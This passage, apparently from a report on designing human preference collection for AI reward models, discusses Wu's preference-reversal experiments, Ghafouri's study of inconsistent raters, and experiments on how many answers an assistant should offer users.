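Wu concludes that the preferences used in training depend on how developers collect them, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The swap came after people chose, so it doesn't show that their original choices were arbitrary. People also couldn't see both responses when they gave their reasons, whereas in many rating tools they can.

It does show that a fluent explanation is weak evidence that someone considered the choice carefully. The team therefore saves each choice before asking for a reason, and keeps both answers on the screen with the chosen one marked. The team asks for reasons on only a random tenth of pairs, because giving reasons takes time and because the students Simonson studied were more susceptible to decoys when they expected to justify their choices. Wu suggested asking people to state their criteria before they choose, but did not test this.

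A team can't rely on the reward model's accuracy to reveal bad judgments. When Wu reversed 10 per cent of the preferences in a training set, one model's accuracy on clean test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses halved once about 16 per cent of the preferences were wrong. For a larger model, the gap halved at about 33 per cent.

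Reversing the preferences in the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed what the models learned, while reversing the 30 per cent with the largest gaps did much less harm. Decoys and position effects probably distort judgments most in close pairs, because people with a strong preference are harder to sway. The team should therefore collect its extra judgments on those pairs.

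### Raters who contradict themselves

The usual remedy for unreliable raters is to remove them. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on a dataset in which 100 people rated, from 0 to 100, how harmful requests to an AI system were. They measured each person's inconsistency by how differently that person rated similar requests. Removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of the requests.

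The verdicts changed because the more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency was not just random noise that would cancel out. This doesn't prove that the consistent raters were right, since someone who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent but may not be paying attention. The researchers leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model. The raters also judged requests rather than choosing between answers.

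Ghafouri and colleagues also found people in the PRISM dataset who gave the same response very different scores. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attribute this to people having no real preference about a greeting, which is plausible. Some of the inconsistency could also be a context effect, because people in PRISM scored opening responses beside those of other models, and the other responses may have been different each time.

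Removing inconsistent raters could also distort the comparison between short and detailed answers. Suppose that 30 per cent of people always choose detailed answers, 10 per cent always choose short ones, and 60 per cent have no preference and choose at random. Detailed answers win 60 per cent of choices. The indifferent people will contradict themselves about half the time when they see a pair again. If the team removes all of them, the detailed answers' share rises to 75 per cent, which makes a mostly indifferent population appear to have a strong preference.

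The team repeats two of each rater's 20 pairs later in the session with the answers' positions swapped, which uses a tenth of its judgments. It excludes people who fail objective checks, such as choosing an answer that is obviously about another subject, but keeps those who only change their minds on a repeated pair. It publishes the result with and without the most inconsistent raters. If leaving them out changes the conclusion, the team should find out who they are and which questions they answer inconsistently before it changes the assistant.

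### How many answers to offer

Raters can tell the team which answer they prefer, but not how many answers a busy user wants to read. To find that out, the team randomly assigns users to see one, two or four answers. For a given question, the same answer comes first in every group, so the groups differ only in the additional answers. Half the users in each group see a short answer first, and the other half see a detailed one.

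Earlier results are a reason to start with only a few options. Alibaba's shoppers bought most often when a message contained two products, and email writers liked three suggestions best but took longest with six. Overload is also more likely when options are complex and people are unsure what they want, as with many questions to an assistant. Neither experiment involved whole answers, so the team has to measure the effect in its own test, and some users will get a worse display while it runs.

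The team asks a random sample of users whether they got what they needed, and measures how long they took and how often they repeated the question. It doesn't rely on how often users select an answer, because that may rise just because there are more answers. A user who leaves without clicking may have given up or may have been satisfied by reading the first answer, so leaving should not count as failure by itself. Before seeing the results, the team should decide whether it would prefer four answers if they helped slightly more people but took everyone twice as long.

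The content of the extra answers matters as well as their number. In *Multiple options*, Apple advises designers to prefer varied options and avoid offering too many. Its example is a map that suggests toll-free, scenic and highway routes. When options look alike, Apple recommends briefly describing the differences. This is professional advice, not an experimental result, but it fits the problems with near-copies. An assistant could offer answers labelled "in brief", "step by step" and "with examples" instead of three wordings of the same thing.

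If the team needs to offer many answers, it could group them under such labels so that users compare three groups before reading anything in full. This should mean less reading, though users may miss a good answer under a label they didn't open. Showing answers one at a time also puts less on the screen, but people in earlier experiments were less satisfied with choices they made this way.

For short and detailed answers, the simplest display may be a short answer with a "more detail" button. A short answer of 60 words takes about 15 seconds to read and a detailed one of 240 words about 60. If a share q of users ask for more and then read the detailed answer from the beginning, the average reading time is

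15 + 60q seconds.

If everyone sees the detailed answer and reads all of it, each person spends 60 seconds, so the button saves time overall as long as fewer than 75 per cent of users press it. This calculation ignores skimming, the annoyance of an extra click, and people who need the detail but don't know it, such as someone who reads a short answer about a medicine and never sees the warning. The short answer therefore has to include any essential warnings.

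Clicks on the button will not show which default is better. Apple warns in its guidelines that behaviour reflects only what people can see and do in an app, so someone who has never seen the detailed answers cannot show that they like them. Even after choosing the short answer as the default, the team should keep giving a small random share of users the detailed answer first, with a button for a summary.
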